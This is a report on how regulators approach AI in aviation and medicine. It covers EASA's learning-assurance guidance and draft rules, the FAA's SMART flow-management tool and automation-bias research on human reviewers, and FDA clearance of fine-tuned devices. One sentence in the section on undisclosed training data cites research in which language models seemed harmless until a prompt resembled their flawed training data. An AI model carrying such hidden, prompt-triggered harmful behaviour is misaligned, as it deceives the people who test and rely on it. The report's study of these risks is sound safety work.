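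NPA stands for notice of proposed amendment, EASA's name for draft rules it publishes for comment. The first NPA responds to the EU's AI Act and sets general requirements for trustworthy AI. The second is to fit those requirements into the rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue the second in 2026. EASA had not yet done so as of 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

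That second draft matters a great deal for air traffic control. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations it intends to change, including those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controllers' licences. Until the draft appears, a provider can read the general requirements but can't see how they will fit the rules it already works under. EASA's current phase of work runs until 2027, according to Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

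EASA can still make guidance binding on a particular applicant by writing its objectives into the conditions for a single certification project. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA has done this for several manufacturers. They expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun alerts and traffic detection as the most likely first uses.

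### Levels of AI

EASA sorts AI into four levels by how much a person does and how much the system decides. The descriptions below come from a paper EASA (2026) wrote for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The examples are not EASA's.

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Overnight statistics on archived radio calls |
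| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | An alert about a wrong readback |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | A model that sets drones' speeds under a supervisor |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A model that controls a sector alone |

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), from mefby's personal blog, explains the two parts of Level 1. In 1A the AI improves what a person perceives, and in 1B it helps the person choose what to do. A tool that alerts a controller when a pilot reads back flight level 350 instead of 250 would probably be 1A. If it also suggested wording for a correction, it would be 1B.

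EASA uses a separate scale for the consequences of failure because a system's level doesn't measure how dangerous it is. For example, a Level 1 tool that displays wrong altitudes could do far more harm than a Level 2 system that adjusts the lighting in the control room.

### Assurance levels and reliance on the tool

Aircraft software has a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Air traffic software has its own scale, the software assurance level. Higher levels on both scales require more evidence.

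Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will initially accept only applications whose AI parts contain nothing at grade A or B, the most critical grades of software. Developers must also have trained the AI parts by supervised learning before putting them into service. The requirements are no looser for an AI part that is a small piece of a larger system.

The grade for a readback checker would depend on how much controllers rely on it. If pilots in a sector make 20 readback errors in 1,000 exchanges, controllers working alone might catch 18, roughly the rates that earlier research found for en-route control. A tool that detects 94% of the errors controllers miss would reduce the number of uncaught errors from two to about 0.1. If controllers came to trust the tool and caught only 10 errors themselves, about 0.6 would get through while it worked, still fewer than two. If it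 silently stopped working, 10 would get through, five times as many as before the provider installed it.

A provider could therefore argue for a low grade only if it had evidence that controllers kept listening. It could no longer make that argument if it used the tool to justify busier sectors.

According to mefby, EASA has also proposed in Issue 03 that one of its boards could lower the required assurance level by one grade if an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. A provider could try to earn it with a trial showing that controllers using the checker miss fewer errors than controllers without it.

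### The operational design domain

The applicant must also state the conditions in which the AI part is meant to work, known as its operational design domain. EASA relies on this description because nobody can trace a neural network's individual answers to written rules. An engineer can at least check whether the network gave an answer under conditions that the applicant tested.

Two cases from an EASA research project show that this is much harder for speech than for numbers. The project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with about €1.46 million in EU funding. A French testing laboratory and two companies, Airbus Protect and Numalis, looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives. In one case, ACAS Xu, they could define the domain by the numerical ranges of the original table, split into parts to match the 45 networks.

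The other case was speech recognition for air traffic control. Slides from the project's closing event, published by EASA (2024), list noise types, place names, accents and speech rates as parts of the system's domain. The system had to cope with French and Chinese accents, fast speech and complex background noise. For noise, the team accepted a score of 3.8 on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality. But PESQ compares a degraded recording with a clean original, which a live radio call doesn't have. A provider could use PESQ to prepare test recordings, but would need another measure to tell whether a live call was inside the domain.

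A text-based readback checker needs a domain for its text as well. The applicant might name the sectors, the speech recogniser that supplies the transcripts, its highest acceptable word error rate and the types of exchange covered. An incomplete list can cause problems, as in the Icelandic test, where the model had not been trained to detect missing readbacks. The applicant would also have to decide what the tool does outside its domain. If the tool stays silent when it can't interpret a call, a controller may assume the readback was correct, so the tool should show that it hasn't checked the call.

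### Learning assurance, step by step

Developers of conventional aviation software trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests run. Neither practice works for a neural network. Its weights have no individual meaning, so they cannot be traced to requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can exercise every neuron, so 100% coverage proves almost nothing.

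EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which is planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished AI part must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on new data and withstand disturbances.

Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down one side from requirements to code and up the other through tests. EASA adds another V for learning, which turns the diagram into a W. The applicant first prepares data, trains a model and tests it, then installs the model on the operational computer and tests it again. For a readback checker, the work would go roughly like this:

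1. The applicant writes the requirements for the AI part, including acceptable levels of robustness. For instance, the applicant might set a limit of two false alerts an hour alongside a minimum detection rate.
2. The applicant sets requirements for the data. The collection might need examples of every error type from every sector and common accent, with two controllers labelling each exchange independently.
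3. The applicant collects the data, divides it into training, validation and test sets, and checks each set against those requirements. Every speaker's calls should stay within one set, because shared voices made van Doorn's results look better than they were.
4. The applicant trains the model, records the software and settings, and shows that the process is reproducible and stable. For fine-tuning, this would mean several runs with different random seeds.
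5. The applicant tests the trained model against each requirement, on the test set and in adverse conditions. The tests should include small changes that ought not to matter, such as "two-fifty" for "two five zero".
6. The applicant converts the model for the operational computer and shows that the conversion hasn't made it worse.
7. The applicant repeats the tests on that computer, then tests the complete system with its radio feed, speech recogniser and display.

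The sixth step can alter the model that passed the fifth. At 16 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. A provider might round the weights to four bits to fit the model into four gigabytes, which could change every weight slightly. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops AI for aircraft, describes preserving performance guarantees during this step as a fundamental requirement. If the hardware changed later, the applicant would have to work out which tests to repeat.

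EASA also wants people to be able to understand the output to a suitable degree. Controllers need a brief reason at the right moment, while engineers and investigators need more technical detail. Chang and colleagues' readback models wrote an explanation with each verdict, but the explanation is more text from the same model and may not reflect how the model reached the verdict. Displaying the assigned and repeated altitudes side by side would be more useful to a controller, who could check them in a second.

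After installation, the provider would have to record the system's inputs and outputs, watch for declining performance and investigate incidents. New waypoints, new pilots or an update to the speech recogniser could expose the checker to conditions its original tests did not cover.

### Guarantees about new data

One of EASA's objectives asks for a quantified guarantee that the model will perform well on data it has not seen. Learning theory offers a guarantee based on the number of different models that training could have produced:

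true error ≤ training error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

M is the number of possible models, m is the number of independent training examples and 1 − δ is the confidence. This formula is useless for a fine-tuned language model. The LoRA correction to a single matrix in the earlier example contains 57,344 trainable numbers. At 16 bits each, there are 2⁹¹⁷⁵⁰⁴ possible corrections, so ln M is about 636,000. With the 2,853 examples that Chang and colleagues used for their readback models, the square root is about 10.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 127 million examples. Sharper formulas exist, but the usual practical answer is a separate test.

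If a model makes a share e of errors on n test examples, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is approximately

e + 1.645√[e(1 − e) / n]

The fine-tuned Llama model gave the wrong verdict on 5.6% of 1,000 readbacks, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at 6.8%. An applicant can use this formula for any model because it doesn't depend on the model's size or training data. But the test examples must be a random sample of the exchanges that the tool will handle, and the model must not have been trained on them. Chang and colleagues' constructed readbacks don't meet the first condition, because 70% of them contain errors. A test can fail the second condition because its examples were in the base model's training data.

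### The base model's undisclosed training data

OpenAI released Whisper's weights, and Alibaba released those of Qwen3-8B, but neither published the full training data. In its September paper, EASA wrote that a machine-learning model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. It suggests that regulators ask how applicants selected and labelled their data and whether the data are representative. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that applicants are expected to document the whole path from raw data to the finished model.

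If the regulator applied those expectations literally to a fine-tuned readback checker, the application would stop at the third step. The provider could document the few thousand readbacks it used for fine-tuning, and repeat the fine-tuning to show that the process is reproducible. It couldn't do either for the original training, in which the model learned English from a vastly larger collection of text.

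The provider can replace some of the missing evidence with tests. Public collections such as ATCO2 and ATCOSIM may have been in a base model's training data, which would make a test on them too easy, so the provider can test on its own recordings made after the base model's release. Tests can also expose unsuitable behaviour the model learned from its original data. For example, American controllers say "point" in a radio frequency where most others say "decimal", and a test could show whether the model treats either word as a mistake.

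Tests are much worse at finding rare behaviour that the provider has no reason to look for. Dubiński and colleagues' models seemed almost harmless until a prompt resembled their flawed training data. If a base model had a similar weakness, a provider that couldn't inspect its training data wouldn't know which prompts to try. After an incident, investigators also couldn't trace a strange error to the training examples that caused it.

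Publishing the data would only partly solve this. No provider could review every item in such a large collection, and nearly all of it would concern subjects other than air traffic control. Data requirements written for one operational domain suit a small network trained on a single task, so EASA would need another way to judge general data, perhaps using the developer's records of how it selected and filtered the text. The law would partly determine who has to supply those records.

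The speech case in EASA's MLEAP research project used wav2vec2, an open pre-trained model from Facebook, as well as models from Airbus. The case is therefore a useful trial of the methods, but it doesn't establish what EASA would approve, and the published slides include a disclaimer to that effect.

A provider could also reduce its dependence on the base model by choosing a model whose maker has published the training data, or by using ordinary software for the most important comparisons. In the Icelandic test, hand-written rules caught more readback errors than the fine-tuned model did, and engineers could read the rules to find out why the software raised false alerts.

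### EASA's position on language models

EASA itself has said little about how it would approve a language model. The introduction to Issue 02 limits the guidance to machine learning, including deep learning, and lists generative AI based on language models among the techniques to be considered as the guidance expands.

The 2025 draft rules cover data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). That wording leaves unclear whether the rules cover fine-tuned language models. Fine-tuning on labelled readbacks is supervised learning, and some researchers class a language model's original training on unlabelled text as unsupervised. An applicant could argue that the draft covers both stages, but would still have to meet its data requirements.

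EASA (2026) released Issue 03 for comment in June and listed reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems as the additions. Its announcement did not mention language models, but the mefby blog, which summarises the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA included large language models in the scope. According to the blog, EASA also left room for off-the-shelf models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of performance. The blog doesn't give the limits, and a second-hand summary of a draft would be a poor basis for planning an application.

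If EASA keeps this approach, it could allow a fine-tuned checker whose failures have minor effects but exclude a model that gives instructions to aircraft. In its September paper, EASA still listed language models among the emerging technologies to discuss at its conference that month.

### When a tool may need no qualification

In its September paper, EASA proposes that requirements for AI tools at organisations that already hold an aviation approval should depend on how people use the tools' output. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, a formal finding that it is fit for its purpose. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

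NASA's work on letters of agreement is a good test of the rule. Suppose a model extracts altitude limits from a letter and a specialist compares each one with the original. The specialist would catch a wrong limit but not a missing one. To verify the output fully, the specialist would have to read the whole letter, so the tool would save less time. Checking a sample would help estimate the error rate, but it wouldn't be enough either.

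The rule is harder to apply to a readback checker because the checker raises no alert for most exchanges. At the rates calculated earlier for the fine-tuned Llama model, 1,000 exchanges with 20 errors would produce about 74 alerts and leave 926 exchanges without one. A controller would look into the alerts, but would independently check the other exchanges only if they still listened to every readback as carefully as before.

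A live checker that alerts controllers during a shift may not qualify for the exemption. EASA distinguishes AI systems that support operations or human decisions from AI tools that find patterns in large data sets or prioritise safety information, and a live checker looks more like the first kind. The same model would fit the exemption better if analysts used it to find suspicious exchanges in past recordings and then listened to those exchanges, provided that nobody assumed the remaining recordings were free of errors.

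### The industry standard in preparation

Regulators usually leave the technical detail to industry standards. EUROCAE and SAE, a US engineering standards body, are jointly writing one for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their working group began with a statement of concerns in 2021, in which it concluded that existing methods alone could not provide enough confidence in machine learning.

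The draft resembles EASA's process and shares its W shape and learning assurance. It adds a stage between the design of the whole system and the existing standards for software and hardware, which stay unchanged. In that stage, developers treat a model and the software that prepares its inputs and outputs as one unit. For the readback checker, that unit might include the program that turns "two-fifty" into 250, so developers would have to test that program together with the model.

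The first edition will cover only grades C and D, because the group hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it to be published in mid-2026, but June workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed the end of 2026 as the planned date (*AI-based Tooling*, 2026).

EASA worries that the standard may arrive too late to support its new rules. It will recognise the standard only if it serves air traffic management as well as aircraft, covers the development of a model from start to finish, and reflects experience from a wide range of uses.

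More fundamentally, FAA officials think the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. They want applicants to set measurable requirements for the trained model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the intended domain. The FAA has tried this case by case. For example, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a grade D function.

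The FAA's approach seems better suited to a model whose training history is undisclosed, since an applicant can measure the finished model without knowing that history. The missing history is still a problem, though, because the FAA also wants the modelling data to cover all valid inputs. The FAA's approach also relies more on tests, which can't demonstrate very low failure rates. EASA looks at data and process partly because of that limit.

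### Criticisms and EASA's replies

Bezzecchi and colleagues complain mainly that EASA and the FAA may ask for different evidence. A manufacturer might then have to do the certification work twice, which could make some useful AI systems too expensive to develop. They want both regulators to accept the joint standard and run pilot projects together. The two regulators have jointly promised to reduce duplicated work. In its September paper, EASA wrote that it doesn't expect other authorities to copy its model unchanged, and offered common terms and questions instead.

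The MLEAP team reported that developers often do not address whether their data are complete and representative, that good data are expensive, and that few tools exist for checking either property. Both properties are central to EASA's process, so an applicant could understand an objective and still have no accepted way to meet it. EASA commissioned the project to find such methods, and said in Issue 02 that it would use the results to fill in its guidance.

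*ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), by two pilots' associations, argues that AI must support pilots, not replace them, and that people must keep full control and accountability in all operations. Six months later, EASA published Issue 03, which explores Level 3 operations in which the human user may be absent. EASA calls its approach human-centred and accepts that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, but this does not meet the associations' demand for full human control.

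## The US flow-management tool SMART and the limits of human review

The FAA has made human review central to its case for SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI tool that recommends changes to flights' routes and schedules. The FAA launched SMART on 21 September 2026 around three Washington-area airports and extended it nationwide seven weeks later. Controllers still keep aircraft apart, so a bad recommendation is unlikely to cause a collision by itself. But the FAA has published little evidence of how good the recommendations are, and experiments show that people who rely on automated advice miss some of its mistakes.

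### What SMART does

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to forecast where demand will exceed capacity. It then suggests different routes or departure times. The Department of Transportation gave The Dallas Morning News one example, reported in *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport*. A cargo flight from Tampa was due at Dallas–Fort Worth when the airport had more arrivals than it could handle. SMART recommended a shorter route further south, controllers accepted it, and the aircraft arrived 12 minutes early. The department didn't name the operator or give the date.

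People review each recommendation in three places, as Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them.

According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations rather than improve safety, and it does not keep aircraft apart. Its mistakes could still make controllers' work harder. Suppose a sector can handle 15 aircraft and 12 are already expected. If SMART sends six more flights through it to avoid a storm, the local manager has to notice the overload and refuse some of them, or the controllers will have 18 aircraft to separate.

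Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, is building SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract it won in June 2026. The contract also covers the replacement for the FAA's ageing flow-management software. According to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the company already supplied a similar tool, Flyways AI, to Alaska Airlines and other carriers. That experience is useful, but SMART's advice has to work for everyone using the same airspace, whereas an airline dispatcher plans only one company's flights.

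### What is known about its models

The FAA has not disclosed which models SMART uses. Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* describes the tool as predictive AI and machine learning, not generative AI. Nothing public identifies it as a fine-tuned language model, so the results of the language-model experiments described earlier don't apply to it directly.

Official descriptions have not clarified much about SMART. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it essentially "dumb AI" in October, but he told The Dallas Morning News that it "uses super intelligence". MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* lists air traffic control communications among the inputs but doesn't specify whether these are recordings, transcripts or data messages.

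The same MeriTalk article reports that 23 House Democrats feared SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". A predictive model doesn't invent text as a language model can, but it can produce a precise forecast that is badly wrong, for instance if its weather data is half an hour old. A reviewer looking at the same data might not notice the error.

### Results and validation so far

By 10 November, SMART had contributed to new routes for 180 flights, fewer than four a day, according to FAA figures that Ryan reports. On average, each flight took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel, for a total saving of 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons. El Destape's *Cuál es el país que comenzará a usar IA para reordenar vuelos* points out that the FAA didn't explain what it had compared these flights with. If it used the routes the airlines originally filed, some of the saving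 might have happened anyway, because controllers often give pilots shortcuts.

The figures also omit the recommendations that people rejected and any delay the changes caused to other flights. They provide almost no evidence about rare problems. Even if none of the 180 reroutes overloaded a sector, the true overload rate for such reroutes could still be as high as about 1.7% under the 3/n rule.

The FAA had planned a 90-day validation period ending on 20 December, but it expanded SMART to all 22 en route centres on day 50. Officials told Davis's outlet, NewsNation, that operational testing, employee training and assessments had preceded the expansion. The lawmakers who asked for the evidence had not received it by late November.

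FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford explained the decision at a House hearing on 1 December, which MeriTalk covered in *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. He said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, to help them choose better routes for the flight plans they submit. He said the agency had expanded it because aviation companies and others wanted to test it beyond the capital region, and that a safety officer was working with the project. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none.

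Testing a planning tool across the country is reasonable if its bad advice does little harm, since tests in Washington alone wouldn't cover every kind of route and storm. But without a pass mark set in advance, nobody outside the FAA can tell whether SMART has passed.

Three days after the expansion, a failure in the FAA's communications network stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause, saying it doesn't feed information directly into the control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. Bedford traced the failure to a contractor's faulty installation of network equipment, as Texas Public Radio reported in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

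### Support and objections

Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, told NPR, in an interview carried by KUNR, that the AI does the computation and the human operator makes the decision. He compared SMART to a chess aid that lets traffic managers see four or five moves ahead. Bedford told the House hearing that nineteen flights to Reagan National had to divert when a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and that SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route them around it.

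Airlines were uneasy about SMART before its launch but supportive once it launched. In June, FAA adviser Steve Fulton said operators were telling the agency "You're going too fast", according to Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*. Days before the launch, airlines still didn't know whether they could opt out, according to a Politico report summarised in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026). At the launch, United's chief executive said SMART could significantly reduce delays and cancellations in bad weather, and Delta's chief executive said the airline was actively involved in development, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. Neither statement included test results.

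WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had not been involved in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not speak to its effect on controllers. Controllers, who receive the extra traffic, therefore had no formal part in checking the tool through their union. The union neither endorsed SMART nor called it unsafe in that statement.

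Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called on the FAA to suspend SMART the day it launched and accused the agency of using constituents as "guinea pigs". A later conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. Beyer still helped lead a letter on 9 October asking for a pause, and called for controller feedback and independently verified testing, FedScoop reported in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

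On 13 October, House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to examine SMART's risk assessments and performance standards. Another letter, on 24 November, cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who objected to the pace of the rollout. According to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, the FAA declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers directly.

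### The FAA's policy on AI

The FAA set out its general approach in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), two years before SMART. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, whose behaviour stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. Engineers can test learned AI before releasing it, but learning AI needs continuing checks because it may have changed since it was tested. By this definition, a fine-tuned model with frozen weights is learned AI.

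The roadmap also favours starting with low-risk uses and building on that experience, adapting existing aviation safety methods, and relying on industry standards. It warns against personifying AI, because doing so can obscure which people are responsible for it. It is a plan, though, and doesn't set an error rate or a required number of tests.

The most specific later rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 and which applies to the whole US government. It lists "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" among the AI uses presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects with an independent review, and train its operators. In their October letter, published by the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked whether the FAA had classified SMART as high-impact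 and requested written reasons if it had not.

Under the memorandum, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so human review would not settle whether SMART is high-impact, though the FAA could argue that the tool only advises on traffic flow and controls nothing. The lawmakers also asked for the signed safety risk assessment that the FAA's own procedures may require. That request matters more than usual because the FAA regulates itself when it provides air traffic control, as a former safety official told NPR in *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (2026).

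### How well people catch automated mistakes

EASA has already accepted that placing a person in the loop is not enough, and experiments on air traffic control support that view. For *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman asked experienced controllers to handle simulated traffic with and without a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the tool worked reliably, controllers detected conflicts better and had a lower mental workload. When it failed to flag a conflict, controllers were more likely to miss that conflict than when they worked without the tool. Eye tracking suggested that they missed it because they had been looking at the radar display less.

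An experiment with students helps quantify this trade-off. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had participants monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an aid that alerted them to most events but missed a few. These participants noticed 59% of the events the aid missed, while participants without an aid noticed 97% of the same events.

If the aid flags a share a of all events, people respond to every flag, and they notice a share h of the rest, then

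share of events missed = (1 − a)(1 − h)

With h at 0.59, an aid that flags 90% of events leaves 4.1% unnoticed, more than the 3% that people miss when working alone. An aid that flags 99% leaves 0.4%. The aid has to flag about 93% of events before it helps. The exact figure won't carry over from students to traffic managers, but the calculation shows why reviewers' performance alone can't establish whether a tool is safe. An aid that makes people less watchful can still reduce total errors if it flags enough events, but a mediocre one can increase them.

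Managers who review SMART's output could make the same kind of mistake. If they stop looking for congestion themselves, they may miss a bottleneck that SMART failed to predict. They may also accept a bad reroute because SMART is usually right.

Like other safety layers, SMART's three rounds of review can fail together, for instance when all three reviewers trust the same faulty weather data. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two students working together missed automation failures, and followed wrong advice, as often as one student alone. SMART's reviewers should do somewhat better than those pairs because they work in different places, and a local manager knows things that Washington may not, such as which controller has just gone home sick. How much better depends on whether each reviewer checks the information or assumes that someone else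 has.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed nearly 500 conflict alerts from real operations at five US en route centres. About 45% of the alerts were false, but the researchers found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them late. Controllers had often begun to resolve a conflict before the alert sounded. Because they were still controlling the traffic themselves, they had their own picture of it, which someone whose only job is to approve recommendations may not have.

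### Time to intervene and loss of skill

A reviewer also needs time. SMART's forecasts cover hours, days or even weeks, so a manager can consider a new departure time while the aircraft is still at the gate. But a jet flying at 480 knots covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so it could travel more than the separation distance while a controller spent a minute checking a suggested turn.

The Überlingen collision shows how little time can remain when automation fails unnoticed. According to the German investigators' 2004 report, maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on the controller's screen, and the controller didn't know. Only about 43 seconds remained before the collision when the controller told one aircraft to descend.

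Specialists will have less time for each review if SMART becomes popular. With fewer than four reroutes a day, they could examine every one in detail. With 500 recommendations a day, a single desk staffed around the clock would have less than three minutes for each. The FAA could add desks, but such a tool is meant partly to save time and staff.

People may also lose the skill they need to judge the advice. The best evidence comes from pilots. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more when automation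 was flying tended to do worse on those tasks.

A traffic manager's work is almost entirely mental tasks of this kind. After several years with SMART, a manager might be less able to plan around a line of storms unaided, which they would have to do whenever SMART was unavailable. The November network failure didn't involve SMART, but a network failure can make a cloud-based tool unreachable on a day when managers badly need it. Regular shifts without SMART would keep the skill in use, but would give up some of the time and fuel that SMART saves.

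### Training, displays and familiar advice

Training helps people catch an aid's errors, but only partly. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards than those who had only received a warning about possible failures. Some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. In the study of students working in pairs, training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but not how many events they missed when the aid gave no alert.

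The lawmakers' October letter cites Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), which concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that practice with real failures can still reduce it, so traffic managers should see SMART fail in training before they depend on it. According to the letter, some frontline staff heard about SMART only days before its launch, or not at all.

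Better displays can help people decide when to trust a system. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches with an aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Half of the pilots could also see the aid's current confidence level. Those pilots had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. For SMART, an equivalent display might show a range for the storm's arrival time and the age of the weather data. It would help only if the stated confidence was accurate. The FAA could check this by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

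Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Strategic Conformance*, tried matching advice to each controller's style. They recorded how 16 controllers solved simulated conflicts, and later showed them either their own solution or a colleague's different but workable one, always presented as the computer's advice. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster, but still rejected some of them.

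This could stop controllers from ignoring good advice, but could also lead them to accept more bad advice. They may check a wrong recommendation less carefully when its style is familiar, and a tool that copies a manager's habits will also copy the manager's blind spots. The experiment used workable solutions, so it measured whether controllers accepted advice, not whether they could spot an error.

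The FAA could measure how often reviewers catch bad recommendations by planting some among good ones in a simulation and counting how many pass all three reviews. If reviewers stopped all of 29 representative planted errors, the FAA could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of such errors. To show with the same confidence that they catch at least 99%, the FAA would need them to stop all of 299. It would have to reproduce a normal workload and not tell reviewers which recommendations were planted. In live use, the FAA would also need a record of every recommendation that reviewers accepted, changed or rejected. The lawmakers asked in October whether it keeps one.

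## Medical devices that use AI and the approval of later updates

A fine-tuned model that passes its tests will usually need retraining later, for instance when an airport renames its waypoints or a hospital buys new scanners. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get such updates approved in advance. The manufacturer sets out the planned changes, the tests and the pass marks in its first application. If an update later passes those tests, the manufacturer can release it without applying again. The FDA has cleared devices fine-tuned from foundation models, but it is still working out what to do when the base model belongs to another company.

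### Intended use and clearance

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. This includes a program that checks scans for a collapsed lung, but not one that books patients in for the scans. For software that advises clinicians, the FDA also considers how far they can evaluate the advice themselves, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. EASA's proposed exemption for tools whose output someone fully verifies is based on a similar idea.

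Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In the second quarter of 2026, 84 of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised took this route, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The clearance covers a stated intended use, so a manufacturer that wants to sell the same model for a different purpose generally has to apply again, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

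### A fine-tuned model that flags urgent scans

In early 2026 the FDA cleared a device from the Israeli company Aidoc that looks for four urgent conditions in CT scans of the chest and abdomen. Aidoc fine-tuned it from a foundation model and then locked it, so its weights don't change in use. The device alerts a specialist to suspicious scans so they can look at those first. It doesn't diagnose patients or remove scans from the normal queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan.

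Aidoc described its test in a summary that the FDA (2026) published with the clearance letter. The test used 772 scans from six US sites, with 280 for each condition, about half of them positive. Three senior radiologists supplied the correct answers. In the table, sensitivity is the share of positive scans that the device flagged, and specificity is the share of negative scans that it did not flag. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

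| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 94.8% (89.5–97.9) | 95.9% (91.3–98.5) |
| Fluid around the heart | 96.4% (91.7–98.8) | 96.5% (92.0–98.8) |
| Large aortic aneurysm | 97.1% (92.7–99.2) | 97.2% (92.9–99.2) |
| Shoulder fracture or dislocation | 97.8% (93.7–99.5) | 99.3% (96.2–100) |

Aidoc had set its pass marks in advance, including 80% for both measures, and the device passed easily. But the test scans only had to come from a different time or a different hospital than the training scans, so some may have come from hospitals that also supplied training scans. Accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital could be lower, as it was for speech models at unfamiliar airports.

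As with readback errors, the conditions are much rarer in practice than in the test, so most alerts may be false. If 20 scans in 1,000 showed a collapsed lung, the device would catch about 19 of them and raise about 40 false alerts. Searching for more conditions produces more false alerts. A sister device, which the FDA (2026) cleared in January, checks for 11 abdominal conditions with specificities between 95.7% and 99.3%. If its errors were independent, about 24% of scans with none of the 11 conditions would get at least one false alert.

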